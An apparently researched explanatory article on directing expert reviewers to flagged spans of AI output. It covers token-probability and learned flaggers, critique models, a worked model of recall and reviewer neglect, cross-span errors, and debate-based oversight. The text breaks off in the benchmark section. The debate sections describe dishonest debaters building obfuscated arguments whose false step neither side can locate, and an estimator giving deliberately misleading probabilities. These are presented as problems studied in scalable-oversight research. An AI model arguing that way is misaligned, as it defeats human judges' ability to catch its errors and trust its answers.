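# Directing expert reviewers to flagged spans of AI output

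## What flagged-span review is and how flags are made

Flagged-span review is a way of checking long AI outputs, such as programs, translations or chains of reasoning. Software marks the passages most likely to contain an error, and a human expert reads those passages first, or reads only those.

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that writes and edits files on its own) has added refunds to a web shop. The change runs to 1,200 lines across ten files, and the engineer who must approve it has an hour. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case, a ten-file change by the agent Junie. They concluded from workshops with developers that an agent presents reliable and unreliable code with the same confidence, so reviewers resort to reading every line because any line could be wrong.

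Suppose the refund code contains five errors. Three are each in one place: a "less than" that should be "less than or equal", two swapped arguments, and a tax rate with a misplaced decimal point. The fourth is a mismatch, since one file stores amounts in cents and another reads them as euros. The fifth is an omission. The shop wanted a manager to approve refunds above 500 euros, but the code has no step for this.

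If the engineer reads all 1,200 lines without help, she is doing *whole-output review*. A *span* is a contiguous part of the output, such as a phrase, a line of code or a reasoning step. A *flag* is a mark warning that a span may contain an error, with or without an explanation, and the *flagger* is the system that produces the flags. Suppose the flagger marks eight lines, and three of them are the three single-place errors. *Flag precision*, the share of flags that mark a real error, is 3/8, or 37.5%. *Flag recall*, the share of real errors that are flagged, is 3/5, or 60%.

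The two errors without a flag are harder to flag. The currency mismatch is a *cross-span error*, which exists only in the relation between two spans that each look right alone. A flagger could mark both lines, but only if it compares them. The missing approval is an *omission*, so no span of the program contains it. Translation researchers have the same problem with omissions. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a Google system that attaches an omission to the source sentence, because the translation has no words to attach it to. The competition they entered leaves omissions out of its span task.

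Flags may also change how the engineer reads. She might have spotted the currency mismatch unaided, but skim past it when eight other lines are highlighted. *Neglect of unflagged parts* means finding fewer errors in unflagged text than the same reviewer would have found without flags. A reviewer can read a text for the first time only once, so researchers have to compare groups of reviewers or comparable texts. They often insert *planted errors* so that they know what there was to find. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 errors in a set of translations, for instance by negating a statement or altering a number.

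Flagged-span review has become pressing because AI output has grown while reviewers' time has not. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. AI is also doing more research. Anthropic reports that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues also examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half. They treat this drop as only suggestive. Cleaner code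 would also draw fewer comments, so the drop need not mean that reviewers read less carefully, though few of them can have nearly tripled their reading speed to keep up.

### Why one score for the whole output is not enough

The simplest help for the engineer would be a grade for the whole change. Unfortunately a grade can hide the very thing she needs to find. Suppose that a solution has ten steps, and that a scorer gives each step a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely correct. Nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.30. The average is

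(9 × 0.98 + 0.30) / 10 = 0.912,

which looks fine. The minimum is 0.30. Length makes matters worse: put the same bad step among 99 good ones and the average climbs to 0.973, so the longer output gets a better grade with the same fault in it. (If one reads the scores as independent probabilities, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.98⁹ × 0.30, or about 25%. The average suggests nothing of the kind.)

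*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about reasoning traces, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer. The method averages the model's confidence within overlapping windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), then judges the trace by its lowest window or by the mean of its lowest tenth. It is designed to let software discard bad traces without a human reader, but the lowest window also identifies a place in the trace, which an overall average can't do. However, a window of 2,048 tokens might cover some 200 lines of code, which is too coarse to help an engineer much when she needs to find a specific line.

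In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) similarly object to giving a translated sentence a single score, because the score does not show which words are wrong.

### Four sources of flags

Many flaggers begin with a score for each token. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe how to turn these scores into flags: compare each score with a threshold, join neighbouring tokens that exceed it into a span, and map that span back onto the text. If four successive tokens have error scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the second and third tokens become one flag. A threshold of 0.15 would also include the fourth. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. Min and colleagues calculate both measures over tokens, so a long error counts more than a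 short one. If the measures are calculated over errors instead, as in the refund example, a missing minus sign counts as much as a paragraph-long error.

#### Token probabilities and other measures of uncertainty

The scores that take the least computation come from the model that wrote the text. A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token. A flagger can therefore mark tokens the model gave a low probability, or places where the probability was spread across many candidates. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the candidates.

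Suppose a model is about to name a variable and gives four possible names a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). A few lines later the program needs −1, but the model writes 1, having given the digit a probability of 0.97 and the minus sign 0.03, for an entropy of 0.13. A flagger based on entropy marks the harmless name and misses the bug. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which low probability causes a function name to be highlighted while the real error is a 1 in place of −1. These probabilities measure how many other ways the text could have continued, which sometimes coincides with doubt about whether it is right but sometimes reflects only a choice of style.

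Sarti and colleagues used a more elaborate measure of uncertainty. They ran a translation model ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and scored each word by how much its log-probability varied between runs. This method requires access to the internals of the model that produced the translation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to measure whether a programmer will have to change a token, which is closer to what programmers want to know. They had six programmers correct the model's code for each task, then scored each token by the share who changed it. A token changed by three of the six scores 0.5. This method only works for code that people have already corrected, so a general version would have to learn from records of many programmers' edits.

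#### Detectors that learn from human-marked errors

Such records exist in translation, where professional translators have for years highlighted errors in machine translations and graded each one minor, major or critical. If a leaflet prescribes 5 mg and the translation has 50 mg, the translator highlights "50 mg" and labels it critical. A model trained on enough of these marked sentences can learn to mark errors itself.

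Guerreiro and colleagues trained their detector, xCOMET, partly on 176,000 samples of this sort, and added artificial critical errors because real ones are rare. The detector takes the translation along with the source sentence, a reference translation or both, and gives each word piece one of four tags: OK, minor, major or critical. Adjacent pieces with error tags form one span, which takes the most severe tag inside it. So if "50" is tagged critical and "mg" minor, the flag covers "50 mg" and is marked critical. The detector can also compute a score from the spans, with penalties of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. A translation with one critical error and no others scores (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6, and the reader can trace the lost 0.4 to the flagged span.

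Juraska and colleagues had a language model list the errors in a translation, each with the faulty words and a severity. Software must then find those words in the translation, but their location can be ambiguous. In one English–German data set, 21% of the marked spans, often punctuation or short common words, occurred more than once. Their model therefore adds neighbouring words until the quotation matches only one place.

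Human marks are expensive, so Min and colleagues use critic models instead. They ask several critics to point out faulty fragments in mathematical solutions, repeat the request, and average the answers token by token, giving more weight to the critics that agree best with stronger models. They then train a small detector on these averages, though it presumably learns to miss the errors that the critics miss.

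Another kind of detector uses the internal activity of the model that writes the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) attaches a small classifier to that model and gives each span the highest error score of any token in it. Averaging would be a problem within a span too, because annotators' spans are often longer than the actual error, and the other tokens would dilute the score of the one that matters.

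#### Scorers that rate each reasoning step

Mathematical solutions come in steps, so the flagger can rate them one step at a time. Researchers call such a scorer a process reward model. For example, a solution might have three steps: 12 crates of 15 bottles make 180 bottles; removing 30 broken ones leaves 140; half of 140 is 70. The second step is wrong, since 150 remain. The third step divides correctly but gives a wrong number because it starts from 140, so it is unclear whether it counts as an error.

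*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, where a prefix is the solution from its start up to a given step. A prefix is correct until the first error and incorrect from then on. A scorer might estimate the chance that the solution is still sound at 0.97 after the first step, 0.20 after the second and 0.12 after the third. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a simple rule to turn these scores into a flag. It flags the first step that scores below 0.5, and if there is none, it treats the whole solution as correct. In this example, it flags the second step, where the mistake is.

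This method is designed to find only the first error. If that error is at step two, an unrelated error at step nine gets no flag, so the reviewer has to either correct step two and run the scorer again or check the later steps without flags. The method also requires output that divides into steps. Min and colleagues object that much of what models write has no clear boundaries between steps, and the refund program is an example.

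#### Critique models that quote and comment

A *critique model* is a language model that quotes parts of an output and writes what is wrong with each. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's CriticGPT. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the directory /safedir. The answer checked this with startswith(), which tests whether a piece of text begins with certain characters. CriticGPT attached a comment to the faulty passage, describing the check as insecure because a user could get round it with a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name. For example, the path /safedir_old/passwords would pass because it begins with "/safedir". The critique also suggested a safer function.

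The comment gives the engineer a claim she can check in a minute. If the code had only been highlighted, she would have had to work out the flaw herself. But a critique model can write an equally fluent comment about a bug that doesn't exist, and dismissing that probably takes longer than dismissing a stray highlight.

There is no token threshold to turn here, but McAleese and colleagues built an equivalent. Their software samples many critiques of the same answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

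quality score + bonus × number of highlighted passages,

where a second model supplies the quality score. Take a critique with score 2.0 and two highlights, and another with score 1.5 and five. At a bonus of 0.1 the short critique wins, 2.2 to 2.0. At 0.3 the long one wins, 3.0 to 2.6. Whoever sets the bonus decides how many flags the reviewer gets.

Some marks on code come from none of these sources. The developers who worked with Gullstrand Heander and colleagues sketched a view that marks a changed line as risky if it has rarely changed in the project's history. Such a mark can usefully direct attention even where nothing suggests a mistake, so flag precision is a poor way to judge it.

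### Four ways of using flags

The same eight flags can reach the engineer in different ways, and what matters most is what becomes of the other 1,192 lines.

She may read only the flagged spans, with enough of the surrounding code to judge them. She then decides whether each of the eight flags is right and approves everything else unread. This arrangement saves the most time but also depends most on flag recall, since the currency mismatch and the missing approval, which were not flagged, both go live in the shop. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) mentions a cruder form of this practice, in which software removes the segments it judges free of errors before human annotators begin.

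Or she may read the flagged spans first and then go on to the rest. *Flagged-span review* covers both this and the stricter practice of reading only the flagged spans. If the eight flags take twenty minutes, she has forty left for the remaining lines and must read about thirty a minute. She has to ration her attention and decide when she has seen enough, and the unflagged code gets whatever time and energy remain. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) sets up a similar order for people who correct logical formulas, but for whole formulas instead of spans. A model judges each formula, and reviewers leave the approved ones until last. The editing tool that Sarti and colleagues gave their translators imposes no order. It shows the full text with highlights, removes a highlight once the translator edits the word, and has a button that clears all highlights from a segment.

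A *pre-filled review* starts from a draft written by the flagger. The engineer mostly edits this draft, keeping, rewording or deleting its comments, and adds her own. McAleese and colleagues did this by putting the critique model's output in the form that the human reviewer would otherwise have filled in from scratch. The engineer can still read the unflagged lines, but the draft doesn't direct her to them, so she will report the currency mismatch only if she looks for problems that the draft doesn't mention. How closely she looks may depend on how finished the draft seems. An earlier tool from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, made it quick to get from a critique back to the text. Clicking a critique highlighted the passage it quoted, and a button scrolled to that passage.

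Finally, she may read the whole change unaided, write down what she finds, and only then see the flags, which serve as a second opinion. Every line gets one reading that no flag has influenced, but this takes the full reading time plus the time for the flags, so the engineer with one hour cannot do it. The nearest working example is *QuanReview* (2026), a tool for people who mark quantities, rather than errors, in documents. It pairs the human's spans with a model's spans wherever they overlap and shows the disagreements one at a time, and a reviewer accepts either version or combines the two. Where only the model marked something, the tool keeps it out of the corrected data and queues it for a second round of annotation, because the human may have missed a real item.

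## Theory: time saved, errors missed, and errors spread over several spans

A few quantities decide which of these ways of reading is worth the reviewer's time. Let r be flag recall, d_f the share of errors in flagged spans that the reviewer recognises, d_u the share she recognises in unflagged spans, and d_0 the share she would find in the same output without flags. With flags, the share of all errors she finds is

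r·d_f + (1 − r)·d_u.

If this exceeds d_0, the flags have helped the reviewer find more errors. If she reads only the flagged spans, d_u is zero. If she also reads the rest, and the unflagged errors are no harder to spot than the flagged ones, neglecting the unflagged parts means that d_u is below d_0.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an output has 100 spans and 4 errors, each inside a single span. Without flags, the reviewer takes 30 seconds per span and recognises 60% of the errors. The flagger marks 10 spans with a recall of 70%. The reviewer spends a minute on each flagged span and recognises 90% of the errors there.

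| Way of reading | Errors found, on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-output review | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 50 minutes |
| Flagged spans only | 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 | 10 minutes |
| Flagged spans, then 10 seconds on each other span (d_u = 0.3) | 4 × (0.63 + 0.09) = 2.88 | 25 minutes |
| Flagged spans, then 30 seconds on each other span, without neglect (d_u = 0.6) | 4 × (0.63 + 0.18) = 3.24 | 55 minutes |

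The flags look even more useful when the reviewer is short of time. After 10 minutes of unaided reading, she has covered 20 spans and found about 0.48 errors, compared with 2.52 with flags. But if she reads only flagged spans, she can't find many more than 2.52 however long she spends, because on average 1.2 of the 4 errors have no flag.

Flags alone beat whole-output review when r·d_f is greater than d_0, so the break-even recall is

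d_0 / d_f = 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

At a recall of 0.6, she finds 2.16 errors using flags alone, fewer than she would find unaided. If she recognised only her usual 60% of errors in flagged spans, the break-even recall would be 1, and using flags alone could save her time but never help her find more errors. Her recognition rate in flagged spans, d_f, therefore has to rise, for example through the extra half-minute per span or a comment that explains the suspected fault.

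Flag precision mainly affects how much time the reviewer saves. Of the 10 flags in the example, 2.8 mark real errors on average, a precision of 28%. If the flagger needed 50 flags to reach the same recall, precision would fall to 5.6% and reading the flagged spans would take 50 minutes, which would eliminate the time saving. The extra false alarms would probably also make the reviewer less careful with each flag, which would lower d_f.

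How much the reviewer can neglect unflagged text depends on the flags' recall. At a recall of 0.7, the flagged errors she catches are enough to put her ahead of d_0, even if she catches no others. At a recall of 0.5 they contribute 0.45, so she needs a d_u of at least 0.3 to match whole-output review. At a recall of 0.3 she needs a d_u of 0.47, which leaves little room for neglect. A reviewer who relaxes on unflagged text is therefore more likely to do worse than whole-output review when recall is low. How much reviewers relax has to be measured by experiment, as in the study of professional code reviewers described later.

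The example also treats all errors as equally hard to spot, although the flagger and the reviewer may find the same ones easy. If, unaided, she recognises 80% of the errors that the flagger marks but only 13% of those it misses, her overall rate is still about 60%. Reading the other 90 spans at full speed would then take 45 minutes and find about 0.16 more errors on average. If the rates were 50% and 83% instead, the same 45 minutes would find about one more error. Reading the rest may therefore be worthwhile with one flagger but not with another that has the same recall.

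### When the missed errors are the severe ones

Counting errors ignores how much each one matters. The translation error detector xCOMET gives a minor error a weight of 1 and a critical error a weight of 10. If three of the four errors are minor and the fourth is critical, their total weight is 13. Whole-output review finds 60% of that weight, or 7.8.

Now give the flagger a recall of 80% on minor errors and 40% on critical ones. Its overall recall is still (3 × 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7, and flags alone still find 2.52 errors on average. By weight, however, they find only

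3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 5.76.

The reviewer finds slightly more errors than with whole-output review but prevents about a quarter less harm. Adding the ten-second skim raises the harm prevented to 7.74, roughly the same as whole-output review, and she still takes only half the time. The break-even recall is still 0.67 if recall is measured by weight, but the weighted recall here is only 6.4/13, or 0.49.

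A flagger could easily have this weakness. For instance, one based on token probabilities can miss a critical error, like the missing minus sign in the earlier example, if the model gave a high probability to the tokens it wrote. Anyone who chooses a flagger by its overall recall should also ask for its recall on severe errors alone. Severe errors are rare, so that figure will be based on far fewer cases.

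### Checking unflagged spans at random

A team that lets reviewers skip unflagged text can still check a random sample of it. If a fraction p of unflagged spans contains an error, a random sample of n spans contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the team finds no errors in the sample, the 95% upper bound on the error rate in unflagged spans is about 3/n. The bound is about 10% for 30 spans and 1% for 300.

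For a single output, this bound is usually too loose to help. In the example, finding no errors in a sample of 30 of the 90 unflagged spans would still be compatible with seven errors among the 90. The rule of thumb gives nine because it overstates the bound when the sample is a large part of the pool. If there is just one unflagged error, a sample of 30 misses it two times in three.

Random checks are much better at measuring a flagger across many outputs. Suppose a team has 100 outputs like the one in the example, with 9,000 unflagged spans in total, and reads three random unflagged spans from each. If these 300 spans contain 4 errors, the estimate for all 9,000 is 120 errors. If the flags marked 280 real errors, the estimated recall is 280/(280 + 120), or 70%. But the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 90%, so even after 300 checks the team can't tell whether recall is above the break-even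 of 67%.

The auditor also misses errors. If she recognises only 60% of the errors she reads, a sample in which she finds none gives a bound of about 5/n instead of 3/n. She should therefore read audited spans more slowly than usual, ideally without knowing that the flagger passed them.

Whether random checks can confirm a conclusion also depends on how many errors it would take to overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers support it. Suppose the system counts 66 supporting papers out of 99. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly counted. Each random check then has about a one-in-four chance of finding a miscounted paper, and ten checks will find at least one about 95% of the time.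 But if the system counts only 50 supporting papers, a single miscount overturns the majority, and the checker has to look at all 50 to rule one out.

A program is usually more like the 50-paper case. One misplaced decimal point in the tax rate makes every refund wrong, and a random check of 10 spans out of 100 has a 10% chance of including that error.

### Errors that lie between spans

So far, every error has been inside one span, but an error can also involve two. For example, one function might return a waiting time in seconds, say 30, while the function that calls it expects milliseconds. The program then waits 0.03 seconds instead of 30. Either unit is a reasonable choice, and a programmer could fix the error by changing either function, so there is no fact about which span is wrong.

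Cross-span errors take several forms, and they differ in how much the reviewer has to compare:

| Relation | Example | What she has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | One function returns seconds and its caller expects milliseconds | The place that produces a value and the places that use it |
| Wrong order | One line closes a file and a later line writes to it | The order in which the lines run |
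| Duplication | Two functions each add sales tax to the same price | Every step that changes the price |
| Inconsistent naming | A translated contract uses two acceptable words for "tenant", as if there were two parties | All mentions of the party |
| Accumulation | Twenty roundings are each within tolerance but together exceed it | The whole chain of calculations |
| Misleading whole | Every statement is true but together they suggest a false conclusion | All the statements and the conclusion |

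By contrast, an error that starts in one span and carries into later ones needs only one flag. In the earlier bottle calculation, 180 minus 30 came out as 140, which made the next step wrong too. Flagging the subtraction is enough because it is wrong on its own.

Random checks of isolated spans cannot reveal a cross-span error, however many spans are checked. The checker correctly approves the function that returns seconds, then correctly approves its caller. She could check all 100 spans this way and still miss the mismatch, so the 3/n bound covers only errors visible within one span.

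Sampling pairs of spans instead doesn't help much, because 100 spans form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. Checking them all would take about 41 hours at 30 seconds a pair, and errors that need three spans would add 161,700 triples. Reading a random 30 spans together doesn't help much either, since the sample includes both halves of a given mismatch only 8.8% of the time.

Most pairs of spans are unrelated. Software can list which functions call which, and if each span exchanged data with three others, only 150 pairs would remain. Checking those would take 75 minutes, still longer than reading the whole output once. A reviewer who reads everything in order makes some of these comparisons from memory. For example, she may reach the caller and recall that the value was in seconds. She is less likely to do this if she jumps between ten flagged spans, because if the flags fell at random, both spans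 in a given pair would be flagged only 0.9% of the time.

If a cross-span error replaces one of the four errors in the worked example, whole-output review finds more errors than flags alone, even though the flags work as well as before on the three local errors. This assumes that the flagger rates each span separately and never marks the cross-span error, while an unaided reader recognises it 30% of the time. Whole-output review then finds 3 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.1 errors, and flags alone find 3 × 0.63 = 1.89. Adding the skim to the flags raises their total to 2.16 even if the skim never reveals the mismatch, so the reviewer still finds slightly more errors than with whole-output review, in half the time.

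Omissions share part of this problem, and the benchmarks in the next section measure how well flaggers deal with them.

### Settling a long argument by checking one step

All of this assumes that the flagger rates spans and the human does the rest. AI safety researchers have studied a more ambitious arrangement, in which a second AI system searches a long argument for the one place where a human should look. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

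Irving and colleagues describe a way to check a long calculation in which the judge examines only one step. Suppose Alice claims a result for a calculation with 1,024 steps. She must also state the intermediate result after step 512. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states the result in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and after ten rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) contains a formal version of this halving, in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

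In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge needs to read. They treat the computation being debated as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to an output that doesn't follow from its gate's inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed output and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, this comes to 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 bits. A human reviewer reads explanations rather than bits, so the figure can't be converted directly into minutes, but she would still have only one dispute to settle.

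The disputed gate relates three places in Alice's text. Bob could flag the mismatched waiting time in the same way, by pointing to both functions and saying that one returns seconds while the other expects milliseconds. The judge could confirm this almost at once. A flag can therefore catch a cross-span error if it names both spans and the relation between them. The human's check is easy, but Bob has to pick the right pair out of 4,950.

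*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a debate might go in code review. Bob says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing its steps. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then only needs to look up the version number. A flag on the code alone could not have settled the dispute, because the conflict is between the code and the system it runs on.

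Halving works poorly when every statement is true but the whole is misleading, because Bob has no false statement to choose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem when they tried debate with people. They added a question to each round asking which answer was better given the statements, so Bob could dispute the inference instead of a statement. Flagged-span review could do the same by always asking the reviewer whether the statements together support the conclusion, whatever is flagged.

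Irving and colleagues also proved that, if both debaters play perfectly and the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question (as some fixed power of it), a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge can solve only the much easier problems in the class P. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise cautions against extending the theorem to human supervision of such models, and argues that research on oversight should centre on learning.

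In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A well-chosen fragment can therefore be much more informative than its size suggests, at least to a digit classifier.

Debate differs from expert review in two ways that limit what carries over. A debate decides one question, so one false step is enough to defeat Alice, whereas the engineer who approves the refund code wants to find all five errors. Perfect play also means that Bob always finds the half with the mistake, which is a recall of 1 in the model above.

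### When nobody can find the false step

In experiments that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. This is called the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody knows. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two claims: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. At least one of these is false. But an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factors, and no known method can do that in a feasible time. Splitting the claims further repeats the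 problem. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is far easier than factoring. They found the physics arguments harder to expose.

They also describe how to build such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If ten such claims were independent, the chance that all ten were true for a wrong answer would be 1 in 1,024. An argument for a wrong answer therefore almost certainly contains some false claims, but neither the debater nor the opponent knows which they are.

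To the judge, a long dishonest argument in which nearly every step she checks is correct looks almost the same as a long honest one, in which every step is correct. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to decide for the right side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

This is a problem for flags. Suppose exactly one of 100 steps is false and the flagger can't tell which. The best it can do is give every step a 99% chance of being right, so any threshold will flag either every step or none. A score for the whole output could still correctly be close to zero. The previous section argued that a single score can hide a faulty step that flags would reveal, but in this case only the single score shows that the output contains an error.

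This can happen without any intention to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the problem to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't be sure where they are, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. That means it must be short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

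### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* so that Bob doesn't have to find the false step. Alice is the prover, who breaks the argument into parts. Bob is the estimator, who only says how likely each part is to be true. They first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The corrected version works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward, which is likelier the more probability Bob gave to Alice's answer.
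2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that the new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction that Alice named, Alice gains in proportion to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, Alice loses in the same proportion.
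5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it. The stakes rise each round. At the end the human judges one small claim, and this verdict replaces the implied probability in the last comparison.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The human makes a single judgement per debate, as in halving, but Alice now chooses where the argument goes.

A small example shows why obfuscation stops paying. Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, all of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part 0.9. These numbers are consistent, because one false part in ten makes each part 90% likely to be true and the whole certainly false. Let the human now judge whichever part Alice picks. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low, the part turns out true nine times in ten, for a gain of 0.1, and false one time in ten,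 for a loss of 0.9. On average Alice gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 0.9 is too high also has an average payoff of zero. Alice misses the opening reward because Bob gave the false answer zero probability. So Alice earns nothing from the false claim, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

The same example shows the protocol's weakness. Suppose all ten parts are true, Alice knows this, and Bob dishonestly gives the same numbers. Alice can pick any part, say that 0.9 is too low, and gain 0.1 for certain. But her gain is small compared with Bob's lie, because he has pushed the whole claim from true to false with an error of only 0.1 on each part.

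The protocol therefore needs *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its parts can change the probability of the whole by at most ρ × ε. For ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10. For a majority claim that two thirds of the papers support, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of papers, because Bob would have to be wrong by at least a quarter on some paper to overturn it. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when Bob's probabilities are finally checked against the truth.

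The value of ρ also determines the saving. An argument that splits into ten parts at each of three levels rests on 1,000 small claims. Ignoring constant factors, training needs about ρ³ debates before it gets a useful signal. That is 64 debates when ρ is 4 but 1,000 when ρ is 10, at which point debate saves no work over checking every claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol. First, if Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, answering honestly guarantees her at least a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. If she is right 80% of the time, she can expect about 80% of the minimum against that Bob. Together, these results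 imply that, under the right conditions, an Alice trained to maximise reward against the best possible Bob will answer nearly all questions correctly.

Only the guarantee to an honest Alice requires stability. If the argument is unstable, Bob can still stop a false claim from being rewarded, but a true claim may also fail. For a code reviewer, this would mean sending back sound code because its author couldn't support it robustly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could provide good test coverage, so that the tests together make a strong case even if Bob doubts each one.

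### What the theory leaves open

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to get one in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's probabilities with a procedure that needs the true answers, and they note that nobody could run it, so training would have to arrive at a similar Bob some other way. Their upper bound on Bob's computation also grows very fast with q, the number of subclaims per round. It contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is about 10 billion for ten subclaims, so they assume that q is small and fixed.

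Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that if Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, we should expect arguments that Bob can't defend against. This matters for flagged-span review too, because a small flagger often checks the work of a larger model. The human's verdicts must also be reliable, and Irving agreed with another commenter that systematic human bias could break the method.

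Barnes admired the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She objected that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She was discussing the 2025 version, which defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ per round, but her objection still mostly applies, because a long proof either has a large ρ or needs many rounds, and the saving disappears. Irving agreed and said he hoped for more experiments with human participants.

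Li and colleagues have since removed some of the other limits. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If the debate repeats often enough, Bob will very probably expose a wrong answer to any given question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average over many questions.

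They also prove that nobody can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who can only ask for human judgements on individual claims needs to ask for a number proportional to ρᵈ. For a long argument in which any one error is fatal, this is no better than checking everything. But the proof concerns the worst case, in which the flaw may be wherever the checker is least likely to look. Programmers and translators make some mistakes far more often than others, so a flagger that has learned these patterns may do much better on ordinary work.

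## Benchmark tests of whether flags land on the errors

Researchers can measure flag recall, the r in the formula above, without human reviewers. They run the flagger on outputs with known errors, which were either planted by the researchers or found earlier by experts, and count how many the flags hit. Flags rarely match errors exactly, so researchers also have to decide what counts as a hit, and this decision can change a score severalfold.

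### What counts as a hit

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that recorded a hotel's nightly price as the price for two nights while planning a trip. A later check corrected another item in the budget but not this one. Suppose a similar run has 100 steps, with the mistake at step 40, and a flagger returns steps 43, 71 and 40, ranked from most to least suspicious.

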